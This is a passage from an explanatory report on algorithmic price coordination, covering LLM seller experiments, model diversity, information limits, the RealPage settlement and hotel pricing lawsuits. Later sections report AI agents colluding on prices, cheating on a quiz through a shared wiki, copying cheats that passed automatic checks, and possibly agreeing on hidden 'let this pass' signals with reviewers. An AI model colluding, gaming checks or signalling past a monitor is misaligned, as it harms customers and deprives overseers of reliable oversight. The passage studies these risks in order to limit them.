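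In the same-model markets, the collusion index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its sellers' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away, not because the sellers were competing.

The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it.

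| Mixed market | Collusion index | Same-model average | Price | Same-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
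| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Across all the runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market, and whether that result stays significant after Lee corrects for making seven comparisons depends on the statistical test used. It is also unclear whether variety was the cause, because that market included GPT and Lee ran no market with just the other three models.

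The results for prices are more favourable. In every mixed market, prices were below the same-model average, often by a lot. On Lee's measure of consumer surplus, where 0 is what customers get under monopoly and 1 is what they get under competition, the mixed markets average 0.55 and the same-model markets 0.17. Lee did not test this difference, and most of it comes from the markets with GPT, where mixing stopped the drift to extreme prices. Without GPT the gains are small. Mixing Gemini and Claude left customers paying about as much as before, and it was the most profitable combination because the sellers stayed nearer the monopoly price and seldom froze at 3.00, as Gemini alone sometimes did.

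GPT also made markets unstable. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without it but only 11 of the 100 with it. Among the other three models, mixed markets settled about as often as same-model ones (50 of 60 runs versus 52 of 60), so mixing two models did not in itself prevent stable prices.

### Leaders and followers

Final prices depended heavily on opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped changing them. Prices in a market with two Gemini sellers started higher and usually ended higher too.

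The seller that kept prices up earned less than the one that undercut it. In the two-and-two markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Charging six cents less gave each DeepSeek seller a profit lead equal to about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and Gemini rarely cut its price in response. Economists have long called this pattern price leadership, in which one firm holds the high price while the others charge slightly less and take its customers. An authority that punished whoever raised the price would punish the colluding seller that had gained the least.

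The model that leads on price can earn more than the one that follows. When Keppo and colleagues paired their large and small models, the large one held a steady price early on and the small one gradually learned to follow. In the run they describe in detail, the large model then cut its price to about 1.75 while the small one stayed near 1.80. At those prices, the demand formula gives the leader about 0.34 a round and the follower 0.30. In both studies, the models took on complementary roles because they differed, and neither arrangement required them to work the same way.

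### Why the results differ

A third experiment's results are closer to Lee's. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, mainly study enforcement, but they also ran markets without it. Two companies decided how much of two products to make, and they usually colluded by dividing the products between them. Each run was scored from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.98 when paired with their own copies and 3.22 when paired with each other, with 15 runs for each pairing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no evidence that using different providers reliably disrupts collusion.

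How the sellers differ explains much of the disagreement. Lower patience changes a seller's incentives, and missing data changes what it can detect. Under the patience condition, both should weaken collusion. Using a different provider changes neither incentives nor detection. Keppo and colleagues found almost no reduction in collusion when they varied only model size, and their two models were closely related because DeepSeek had trained both to imitate its R1 model.

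The effect of using different models also depends on the market. In the experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the companies had different costs, so an obvious way to divide the products was for each company to make the one it could make more cheaply. Any competent model can find this solution, whoever trained it. Four sellers choosing prices have no such obvious solution, so differences between their models could matter more.

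Which models the sellers use may matter more than whether they use different ones. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports an average collusion index of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in two-seller markets where both sellers used the same model. All the open models scored below −0.4, which the paper attributes to destructive competition. Replacing one seller's Haiku with Sonnet in an all-Haiku market would make the market more diverse but could easily raise prices. Haiku's score also went from 0.72 to 0.02 with a different prompt, so two copies of one model with different prompts may differ more than two different models do.

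### How could diversity be required?

Competition law already forbids competitors from agreeing to rely on a particular pricing algorithm, and the remedy is simple because they only have to stop agreeing (Iacobucci, 2024). California's rule on a "common pricing algorithm" reaches further, but it applies when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price, as Hovenkamp explains in *algorithmic price fixing*. Neither rule prevents ten hotels from independently choosing the most popular pricing algorithm.

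Merger review could prevent some of this. Iacobucci describes it as the law's usual tool against tacit collusion, because it stops markets from becoming concentrated. An authority could treat a merger of two pricing vendors as suspect if their clients compete with each other. Keppo and colleagues add that the authority should check whether the merger would give competing sellers the same objectives, which may matter more than whether they run the same model.

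A direct mandate might limit the share of a local market that one supplier can serve. If the limit were half, a town with four hotels could end up with two on one model and two on another. In Lee's markets with this two-and-two split, the collusion index ranged from 0.36 below the same-model average to 0.25 above it. Giving every seller a different model worked better, but a city with fifty hotels would soon run out of good models.

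The authority would also have to decide what counts as different. Requiring different brands would not be enough, because two vendors may rent the same underlying model. Requiring different underlying models would be harder to evade, but it would still miss similarities that come from shared training data and imitation. It would be more accurate to compare behaviour, for example by running each product in a standard simulated market, but the authority would have to repeat the test after every update.

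Requiring different algorithms would force some sellers to use worse software, and its mistakes might harm their customers. Testing would also become more expensive, because each additional product adds many combinations to test. Sellers are unlikely to diversify voluntarily. Jo and colleagues show that as customers become more sensitive to price, sellers have more incentive to give up some accuracy in exchange for coordination.

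A general rule requiring competitors to use different pricing algorithms is hard to justify on current evidence. Stopping one vendor from advising all the competitors in a market is easier to justify, because it removes a possible hub for coordination as well as a shared decision rule.

### Mixed teams of AI agents

A company can mix models in its own team of agents without waiting for a law. The best test of whether this helps is *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), which gave groups of agents a four-question quiz with invented answers. For each question, half of the agents had the answer in their private notes and the other half needed it. The rules forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's. All the agents could edit a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so an agent could find another's page only by guessing its exact title. Tan and colleagues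 counted how often an agent that lacked an answer found it on the wiki and used it.

Across five models, the average cheating rate rose from 17 per cent in groups of two copies to 56 per cent in groups of 128. Copies of one model tend to produce the same title, and each extra copy makes it more likely that one has already posted the answer under that title.

Mixing models made these meetings rarer. Tan and colleagues calculate the chance that two agents pick the same title as

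M = Σ_t p_t q_t

where p_t and q_t are the shares of each agent's choices that go to title t. The chance was 0.30 for two copies of Qwen3-8B and 0.64 for two copies of Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.054 for one of each. Qwen's favourite title, which it used about half the time, never occurred to Gemma. All 11 mixtures of the two models cheated less than the weighted average of the same-model groups.

The benefit shrank as the groups grew. The rate in evenly mixed groups was 15 percentage points below the average with four agents, 11 points below with eight and 6 points below with 16. The agents had in effect split into two communities, each behaving like a smaller group of one model. In a group of four Qwen and four Gemma agents, the Qwen agents cheated 40 per cent of the time, close to the 37 per cent for four Qwen agents alone. A community of 64 copies would still have many opportunities to cheat.

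With 16 agents, the cheating rate was 62 per cent for Qwen alone, 73 per cent for Gemma alone and about 61 per cent for an even mixture. A company using Qwen would therefore have barely reduced cheating by replacing half of its agents with Gemma. Switching to a model that cheats less would have reduced it much more. With 128 copies, the rate varied from 13 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 93 per cent for Gemma. A model's size or capability did not reliably predict its rate, so a company would have to measure the rate for each model it is considering.

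The title formula also helps explain why diversity helps with some problems more than others. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers were as different as possible by this measure, since one always opened at 3.00 and the other always at 2.50, yet together they formed the most collusive market in the experiment. The sellers could see each other's prices and adjust, whereas the quiz agents had to match without any help. Different first choices hinder agents that must coordinate without observing each other, but agents that can observe each other have time to overcome the difference.

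Using different models should therefore reduce correlated behaviour, as it did in the simulated auctions of Xu and colleagues, at least where the models make different choices. The benefit is largest in tasks where agents ought to spread out, such as choosing different servers or searching different files. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that in such games, learning agents that start out identical converge on an outcome that lowers their welfare. It also finds that diversity below a certain threshold does not let them escape this outcome, so a small difference between agents may have no effect.

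A company could spread agents out without maintaining several models or accepting a weaker one. It could give each copy of a model a different random identifier, as Ezaki and colleagues did, or assign each agent its own part of the work.

Diversity does much less to stop agents that coordinate for gain. The cartels in the July games of Vending-Bench Arena included models from three developers. The models could write to each other, so they did not need to think alike to coordinate. Mixing models may also fail to prevent copying. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, pairs of Gemma agents that read a page full of other agents' notes posted their own answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent otherwise. The notes on the wiki carried no names, so an agent that found such a page would not know which model had written it.

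### Reviewers from another provider

Many companies have one AI agent check another's work, and a reviewer from a different provider may notice mistakes that a copy would repeat. The size of the benefit depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. Suppose a worker gets 20 per cent of tasks wrong and a reviewer misjudges 20 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of tasks on which both fail is

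0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

If errors were independent, 4 per cent of tasks would get through with an undetected mistake. Nobody has measured ρ for most kinds of work, but the forecasting agents described earlier give an idea of its size. Copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68, which would let about 15 per cent of tasks through with an undetected mistake. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, which would lower that to about 10 per cent. Changing providers would therefore remove about a third of the undetected mistakes, which is useful but far less than a truly independent reviewer would remove.

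Provider names are a poor guide to this overlap. A company could instead collect mistakes its worker agent has made, give them to several candidate reviewers, and choose the one that catches the most. A less capable reviewer from another provider might do worse than a copy of the worker if it doesn't understand the work.

Using different providers for the worker and the reviewer should also make secret signals harder to agree on. If the two had never communicated, they would both have to think of the same hidden mark for "let this pass", much as the quiz agents had to think of the same title. That obstacle disappears if the worker can explain its submission to the reviewer, or if the two work together for months and remember past decisions. The reviewer may also have its own reason to approve bad work, for instance if the company rewards both for the number of tasks completed. In that case,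 changing the reward would help more than changing the provider.

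## Does limiting the information competitors share prevent coordination?

Sellers that run different pricing programs can still keep prices high if each can see what the others charge. But a seller cannot punish a price cut it doesn't know about, which is one reason competition authorities restrict what competitors tell one another. Pricing software makes these restrictions harder to enforce, because a vendor can collect non-public data, such as occupancy or signed contracts, from every seller in a town and use it to advise all of them. In its case against Agri Stats, which collects such data from meat processors, the US Justice Department lists "increased market observability" first among its concerns.

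### How much does a delay help?

The patience condition for the four-seller market assumed that rivals notice an undercut by the next round. Suppose they need k rounds instead. With M, D and C again standing for the profits from monopoly pricing, the best undercut and competition, the seller earns D in each of those rounds and C ever after, so holding the high price is at least as good when

M / (1 − δ) ≥ D(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k · C / (1 − δ)

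This simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (D − M) / (D − C) ≈ 0.56

With a delay of k rounds, the required patience is therefore the k-th root of 0.56. It rises from 0.56 with a delay of one round to 0.91 with six and about 0.95 with twelve.

Whether that is enough to stop collusion depends on how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a month, a company that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's values next month's profit at about 99.1 per cent of this month's. It would do better to hold the price than to undercut its rivals, even if they took twelve months to notice. Undercutting would be worthwhile only if they failed to notice for about five and a half years.

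That calculation assumes rivals punish an undercut forever. A delay in noticing the undercut matters more when punishments end. At a monthly patience of 0.991, two months of competitive prices deter an undercut that rivals notice after one month, but the punishment has to last eighteen months if they notice only after twelve. The punishers also lose profit during that time, and they may start the price war by mistake, because a seller that sees only its own falling sales can't be sure a rival caused them.

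Secrecy therefore prevents coordination best when rivals never learn about a price cut. A landlord posts its asking rent on its website, but rivals may never learn about the free month it offers a tenant who is about to sign. Partial secrecy can also help, at least in simulations where Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's price history from one of two agents.

### The RealPage judgment

RealPage is the largest American provider of pricing software for rental flats. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, accusing it of using landlords' confidential records to recommend rents to their competitors. They settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina's own case against the company continues, according to WSOC-TV.

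The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between using data and training on it. The program uses data when it works out today's rent for a particular flat. If the data showed that the building across the road had ten empty flats, the program could factor that in immediately. In training, developers fit the program's models to past records to predict, for instance, how many tenants will leave when their rent goes up by 5 per cent. Old records can improve such a prediction without revealing what a rival is doing this week.

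| Information | Recommending a rent | Training the models |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rivals' public asking rents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rivals' non-public records held by RealPage | Banned, with two exceptions | Only if at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Facts about rivals that a landlord enters itself | Allowed for that landlord only | Banned |

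Under one exception, if a new building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may fill the gap with records from a different metropolitan area. The other exception covers some survey data from before 30 September 2024.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the age limit. Twelve months is the most common lease length, and only about 7 per cent of leases are longer, so older records provide little information about current contracts. Of RealPage's three models, only the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer may train on rivals' rents.

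Geographic detail is also limited. The three existing models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models trained on non-public data are not allowed to distinguish between states at all. The Department reasons that a state is usually larger than any of the local rental markets in its complaint. An existing model could learn that tenants in Texas move more often than tenants in Ohio, but not how landlords in Dallas price their flats.

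Other terms change the software. According to the complaint, the program calculated a price range from competitors' data and allowed its recommendations to rise above the top of the range but never fall below the bottom. The program must now allow recommendations to go equally far in both directions. Landlords must set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting or make it difficult to refuse. RealPage also may not lower the number of flats the program aims to rent out, which would push rents up. These terms matter because a biased program could raise rents even without confidential data.

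A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Department can extend this by up to 18 months. RealPage pays the monitor and has to provide its code and records of how it trains its models. The monitor can therefore see which data the program uses instead of guessing from its prices, which solves one of the problems with testing from outside. But the judgment lasts seven years, so it will probably outlast the monitor.

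### What landlords can still do

David Fisher of the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that promotes competition, welcomes the proposed settlement's aims in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) but doubts that its terms achieve them. RealPage may go on collecting its clients' confidential records. A landlord could also learn its competitors' plans and enter them into the program. In a town with a handful of large landlords, those plans could cover most of the market. The Justice Department notes that landlords have entered confidential information into one RealPage product before.

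Fisher's most serious objection concerns the shared pricing rule. Suppose RealPage recommends a 20 per cent increase to every client in a city. Each landlord guesses that its competitors have received similar advice, and raises its rents by 10 per cent instead. The landlords have coordinated without using any non-public data. The terms on refusing recommendations don't prevent this, because a recommendation can still influence a landlord who rejects it.

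Old training data can have a similar effect. In the four-seller market, if all the sellers raise their prices from 1.33 to 2.05 together, each loses about 22 per cent of its customers, but a seller that does so alone loses about 93 per cent. A model trained on years when everyone raised prices together could estimate that customers barely respond to price, unless it accounts for what rivals charged at the time. It would then recommend high prices to every seller. Twelve-month-old records could cause this error as easily as new ones. The judgment reduces the risk by keeping rivals' rents out of two of the three models.

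Fisher also worries that the wording might let RealPage argue that the ban protects only landlords who aren't its clients, and so keep pooling all its clients' data. This argument is unlikely to succeed because, according to the Department's explanation, a recommendation may rest only on the landlord's own confidential data and public information. The judgment also allows a court to enforce its terms in light of their purpose, even where the wording is unclear. The Department stood by the terms after receiving eight public comments (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026).

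The Justice Department has since proposed stricter terms for Willow Bridge, a landlord that manages over 240,000 flats, than for RealPage. Under the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), Willow Bridge's own software may not train on outsiders' confidential data of any age, or pool rents from buildings with different owners. But Willow Bridge may also use any product that meets the RealPage terms, and the stricter limits will matter little if it does. The proposal also doesn't treat information as non-public just because it requires a paid subscription, so landlords could still use data services that tenants can't afford.

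### Two lawsuits about the same software

Courts are also treating non-public data as important. Two appeals courts have ruled on hotels that used pricing software from the vendor Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels in Las Vegas. The trial court dismissed their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and then their claim that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn restrained trade, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). The guests appealed only the ruling on the licences. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against them, finding that the licences were ordinary sales contracts that left each hotel free to set its own prices.

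In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, guests sued casino hotels in Atlantic City, and the trial court dismissed that case too. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived it in July 2026. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its confidential prices and occupancy, that Cendyn's program combined the data to recommend rates to all of them, and that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 per cent of the time. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more. The Third Circuit found this odd because casinos earn most of their money from gambling and so have a strong reason to fill their rooms (*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, 2026).

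| | Gibson | Cornish-Adebiyi |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged agreement | Separate licences with the vendor | Conspiracy among the hotels |
| Pooling of confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Following the recommendations | No requirement alleged | 90 per cent acceptance, with obstacles to overriding |
| Result on appeal | Dismissal upheld | Case goes ahead |

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues convincingly that the two decisions on pricing software are compatible, although Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability for Algorithmic Pricing Tools* had predicted that appeals courts might split. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit said that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

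The Third Circuit had to take the allegations as true at this stage, so it did not decide how the software works. The guests still have to prove that Cendyn pooled the data. Even so, vendors now have a good reason to keep each client's records separate. That should make hub-and-spoke collusion harder, but it won't stop sellers from keeping prices high by watching one another. The Third Circuit acknowledges that companies in a concentrated market can do this without an agreement.

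### Should programs ignore rivals' prices?

The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have suggested a stricter rule that would stop pricing algorithms from reacting to rivals' prices, even public ones. The algorithms could still respond to costs and demand. Their 2023 article *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* examines online sales of allergy medicines, where some retailers could change their prices hourly and others only weekly. Brown and MacKay argue that fast, automatic responses can raise prices even without collusion, because a slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will undercut it within hours.

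In the four-seller market, for example, if three sellers use programs that instantly match the fourth's price, all four prices will always be the same. The fourth seller's best choice is then the monopoly price of 2.05. This is true even if it cares only about immediate profit, because it can never undercut its rivals. If the three programs instead charged a fixed 1.33 whatever the fourth seller did, its best choice would be 1.33 too.

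Such a rule would be easier to check than a ban on collusion. Input testing would show whether a program reacts to a rival's price, and the investigator would not have to decide whether the reaction is punishment or ordinary competition. But the rule would also stop programs from matching rivals' discounts. If a competitor cut its price, a seller would keep charging the old price until a person stepped in or the program responded to the lost sales.

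Those lost sales are also the main loophole, because a program could learn to respond to them without ever seeing a rival's price. If there are 100 customers each round, a seller charging 2.05 will usually serve about 19 of them, give or take four, but only about 10 when a rival undercuts to 1.61. With only ten customers a round, the seller's sales would fall from about two to one, which often happens by chance. The rule would therefore hide a rival's price cuts better from a landlord with a few vacancies than from a busy online shop. Hartline, Wang and Zhang's objection to banning implicit communication would also apply to a ban on these indirect responses.

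### Announcements to customers and rivals

Sellers can also coordinate through public statements about future prices. In 2016 the European Commission was concerned that 14 container shipping companies, including Maersk and MSC, regularly announced price increases several weeks ahead. The companies gave the size of the increase but not the full price, and could change their minds later. The announcements were of little use to customers, but they let each company see whether others would follow before it raised its own price.

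A seller benefits from being able to announce a price increase and withdraw it, because the announcement costs nothing, while raising its price alone is expensive. A seller that raises its price from 1.33 to 2.05 while its three rivals keep theirs unchanged loses more than three quarters of its profit until they follow.

The Commission accepted commitments from the companies without finding that they had broken the law. For three years from December 2016, the companies would stop announcing price increases without the resulting price. Any price they announced had to include the main charges, and they could announce it no more than 31 days before it took effect. They could then charge less than the announced price but not more, so a company could still back out of an increase if nobody followed. The commitments gave customers more useful information and left rivals less time to coordinate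 through public announcements. An authority could apply the same idea to programs that publish planned prices.

### Can secrecy hurt buyers?

Competitors can often coordinate using only public prices, as the GPT-4 agents in the study by Fish and colleagues did and German petrol stations may have done. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project made a similar complaint about the RealPage settlement, telling Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Hiding public prices from rivals would be difficult, because a rival can pose as a customer. Under the RealPage judgment, information that a landlord gives to any plausible prospective tenant counts as public.

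Limiting the information competitors share could also backfire. Customers need to see a price cut to reward the seller that makes it. Suppose only half the customers in the four-seller market noticed a cut and the rest went on choosing as before. The best undercut would then bring in about 0.04 extra a round instead of 0.154, so sellers would have less reason to compete. A seller that knows less about the market may also be slow to cut its prices in a slump. Fisher cites evidence that rents fell faster in weak periods where pricing software was common.

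But publishing prices can help sellers more than buyers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that average prices rose 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They concluded that suppliers had become less willing to give discounts because their rivals would see them.

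The proposed Agri Stats settlement carries a similar risk. Agri Stats would have to share most of its information with American meat buyers as well as processors, according to Fortune's *Biden's DOJ sued a data company accusing it of helping Big Meat* (2026). A supermarket could use the reports to find a cheaper processor, so a processor would gain more by undercutting the others, but the others could still detect it. In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, Hepner adds that processors could get around the limits on non-public data by publishing more of it themselves.

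The best arrangement lets customers see the current prices available to them but keeps rivals from learning about each other's private discounts, occupancy and plans. The RealPage judgment comes fairly close to this. It should weaken coordination that depends on a shared vendor's confidential data, but it is unlikely to end high prices in towns where a few landlords can watch each other's websites.

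### Limiting what AI agents see of one another

AI agents can learn about each other through messages, shared memory or the results of each other's actions, so blocking only one of these may not be enough. In an Anthropic simulation, sellers agreed on price floors in writing when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices through a public listings board. Agents in a shared environment can also pass information in ways that nobody intended, so banning messages doesn't block every channel.

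Agents that bid or buy for different owners rarely need information about each other. Their developers can give each agent only its own task and results, and an auction can publish the winning price without revealing who made the losing bids. An agent has less reason to stick to a collusive agreement if it cannot tell whether its partner is doing the same.

Preventing copying requires more selective limits. Vaid's programming agents copied a cheat much more often when the shared record showed that the automatic check had accepted it. A company could let agents read each other's code but show the result of each check only to the agent that wrote the code. This would probably reduce copying but not end it, because cheating also spread in Vaid's networks when the record didn't show the check's results.

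Delay could help here too, by giving reviewers time to act rather than by weakening punishment. If agents see each other's work an hour late, a reviewer has an hour to remove a cheat before anyone copies it. Removing it is better than correcting the record afterwards, since most of Vaid's agents kept copying even after a correction.

A developer can also clear agents' memories between tasks. This erases any understanding the agents have reached with each other, but also much of what they have learned about the work. Keeping factual notes and deleting the conversation may be a reasonable compromise, because in Vaid's experiments the habit of cheating hardly carried over through notes alone. But even a very short memory can support high prices, as it did for the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, which had access only to the last round's prices.

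Changing agents' names and partners makes it harder to punish the right one. Suppose a group of four sellers stays together for another round with probability s, and otherwise its members get new names and join new groups that know nothing of their past. An agent that undercuts escapes punishment as soon as its group breaks up, so the patience condition becomes

δ · s ≥ 0.56

At a patience of 0.95, s has to fall below about 0.59, which means breaking up roughly two groups in five every round. Breaking up groups this often could work in a market where agents make many short deals, but it would work poorly in a software project, where agents need to know who is responsible for what. It might also fail with copies of the same model, which may choose the same high price with any partner.

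### Keeping teamwork without hiding it from the overseer

Isolating agents from each other too much would remove much of the benefit of using several, such as the specialisation in Anthropic's search for security flaws. It could also prolong conflicts that the agents would otherwise settle by explaining their instructions to each other.

A developer should therefore decide what to share based on the task. Agents repairing the same program need each other's code, plans and warnings, but they don't need to see which shortcuts a checker has let through. Purchasing agents for two competing companies don't need to exchange anything. When it's unclear whether agents need a piece of information, the developer can run the task with and without it and compare the quality of the work and the amount of misconduct.

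Limiting what agents can learn about each other removes opportunities to coordinate, but the overseer should still see everything, including the messages, actions and permanent identities of agents that know each other only by temporary names. Hiding this information from the overseer would only remove evidence of coordination. RealPage's monitor has a similar role, with access to the code and training records of a program whose clients are not allowed to see each other's data.

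Closing a communication channel between agents can make oversight harder, because collusion is easier to recognise from a written agreement than from matching prices. If the agents have another way to coordinate, a channel that the overseer can read may be safer than no channel. It would be less useful to the overseer if the agents learned to write more carefully because they knew someone was reading.

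The overseer also has to avoid becoming a hub. Many companies would naturally have one manager agent read every worker's log and then tell each worker what to do. That manager would be like a vendor that pools its clients' data, and its instructions could spread one worker's bad idea to all the others. It would be safer to have a monitor that reads all the logs but reports only to people, and a separate manager that sees only what it needs to assign the work.

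## Can disruptive entrants or new market rules break up coordination?

Hiding information from competitors makes a price cut harder to punish, but a seller still has to cut the price. An authority could bring in a new seller that does not follow the coordinated price (a disruptive entrant), or change the market rules so that a price cut wins more customers.

A coordinated price is vulnerable to outsiders because it is well above cost, and anyone able to serve the customers can profit from the gap. Competition lawyers call a seller that does so a maverick, and merger authorities try to stop its rivals from buying it.

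### A fourth mobile network in France

The best evidence on entry concerns people rather than algorithms. Until 2012, Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom owned all of France's mobile networks. The regulator licensed a fourth company, Free Mobile, in 2010 to stimulate competition. It launched in January 2012 with cheap plans sold only online, without a handset or a minimum contract. Shortly before, each of the three incumbents had launched its own low-cost brand. The French paid 17 per cent more for telecommunications than Americans did in 2011 and 27 per cent less by 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Fighting brands and mobile phone plans* (2022).

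Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021), in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, asked why the incumbents had waited so long to launch low-cost brands. They estimated how customers choose between plans and calculated what each company would have earned with and without such a brand. Even before Free arrived, a company deciding for itself would have gained from launching one, because the customers it took from rivals would have been worth more than the sales its own expensive plans lost. High running costs can't explain the delay, since costs high enough to prevent a launch before Free's entry would also have prevented one afterwards. A tacit understanding to keep cheap plans off the market could explain both the delay and the later launches, because Free's arrival gave each company more to gain by breaking it.

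This evidence is indirect, because it is based on what the companies had an incentive to do. But the French competition authority had fined the same three companies €534 million in 2005 for exchanging sales information and agreeing to stabilise their market shares.

In the working-paper version, Bourreau and colleagues estimate that customers gained about €4.6 billion by the end of 2014. Free's own plans account for 51 per cent of the gain, the incumbents' low-cost brands for 31 per cent, and lower prices on the incumbents' existing plans for 18 per cent. A new petrol station or another shop selling the same bottled water adds little variety, so the gain from lower prices on existing plans is the most relevant part for those markets.

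### Why a newcomer may leave the high price alone

Free Mobile had no customers to lose when it opened, but other newcomers may prefer to profit from the high price. Suppose a fifth seller, with the same costs and an equally attractive product, enters the four-seller market while the incumbents charge 2.05.

| Prices | Newcomer's profit | Each incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer also charges 2.05 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
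| Newcomer charges 1.95 | 0.213 | 0.156 |
| Newcomer charges 1.57 | 0.325 | 0.088 |
| All five charge 1.31, the new competitive price | 0.062 | 0.062 |

If the incumbents never reacted, the newcomer would charge 1.57 and take more than half of the customers. If it expects them to ignore a discount of ten cents but start a price war over a larger one, it will charge 1.95. It then earns more than three times what it would under competition, so it has as much reason as the incumbents to keep the price high. The incumbents also earn more by tolerating the discount than by fighting it. Sellers that priced just below the leader also earned the most in Lee's markets, and GPT-5.6 Sol won customers in Vending-Bench Arena with its one-cent undercut.

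A newcomer makes coordination slightly harder to sustain even if it charges the same high price as the others. The patience needed to hold the monopoly price rises from 0.56 with four sellers to 0.62 with five. Keppo and colleagues also conclude from their simulations that adding sellers reduces collusion.

### Paying a seller to compete

An authority may have to pay a seller to compete harder. In *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, Gal (2023) suggests that the state or a consumer group subsidise an existing seller to run a "disruptive algorithm", which charges a low price for a limited time.

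Suppose one of the four sellers agrees to charge 1.33 in every round. If the other three stayed at 2.05, each would keep less than 5 per cent of the customers. Even if those three kept coordinating perfectly, their best joint price would now be 1.55. The low-priced seller would cut the other sellers' overcharge by about 70 per cent without ending their coordination.

The disruptor would earn 0.142 a round, compared with 0.201 at the coordinated price, so a subsidy of about 0.06 would leave it no worse off. Economists measure what customers gain as consumer surplus, which in this market is

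0.25 × ln[ Σ_j exp((2 − p_j) / 0.25) + 1 ]

It would rise from 0.36 to 0.88, almost nine times the cost of the subsidy.

Gal argues that sellers would accept such an offer because each fears that a rival will accept it first. The example supports her, since a seller that refuses while a rival accepts earns at most 0.099, less than the disruptor earns even without the subsidy. Gal also suggests auctioning the disruptor's role, which could reduce the subsidy further.

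The calculation leaves out the cost of expanding. The disruptor would have to serve 43 per cent of the customers instead of 19 per cent. Gal's first condition for success is that it can do this, or that its rivals don't know it can't. If it could serve only a quarter of the customers, on a first-come, first-served basis, the other three firms could let it sell out and charge the remaining customers about 2.00. A hotel that an authority pays to lower its rates, for example, can't double its number of rooms in response. Gal's other conditions are that the products are similar enough for customers to switch and stay on the market long enough for the disruptor to expand.

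Customers could in principle pay for the disruptor themselves, but each gets the lower price whether or not they contribute, so Gal expects the state may have to pay. She recommends simulating the effect first and keeping the end date secret from the other sellers.

A short disruption may achieve little against software that has stopped learning. The frozen Q-learning programs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso usually returned to their old prices after a disturbance. Programs that are still learning may respond better, particularly if prices are high only because none of them has tried a profitable undercut. But they may learn to raise prices again once the subsidy ends.

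### Algorithms for buyers, and merger control

Gal also proposes a remedy that needs no subsidy, in which customers use algorithms of their own. A buying algorithm could combine many people's purchases into one large order. A seller that undercuts its rivals to win the order gains more at once, while the punishment afterwards is no worse than before. If an order is L times the usual size, holding the high price is still at least as good when

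L × (D − M) ≤ (M − C) × δ / (1 − δ)

with M, D and C as in the patience condition. At a patience of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.08 and D − M is 0.154, so an order more than seven times the usual size makes undercutting worthwhile even if punishment lasts forever. The buyers could also negotiate in private, and the seller's rivals might then never learn of the discount.

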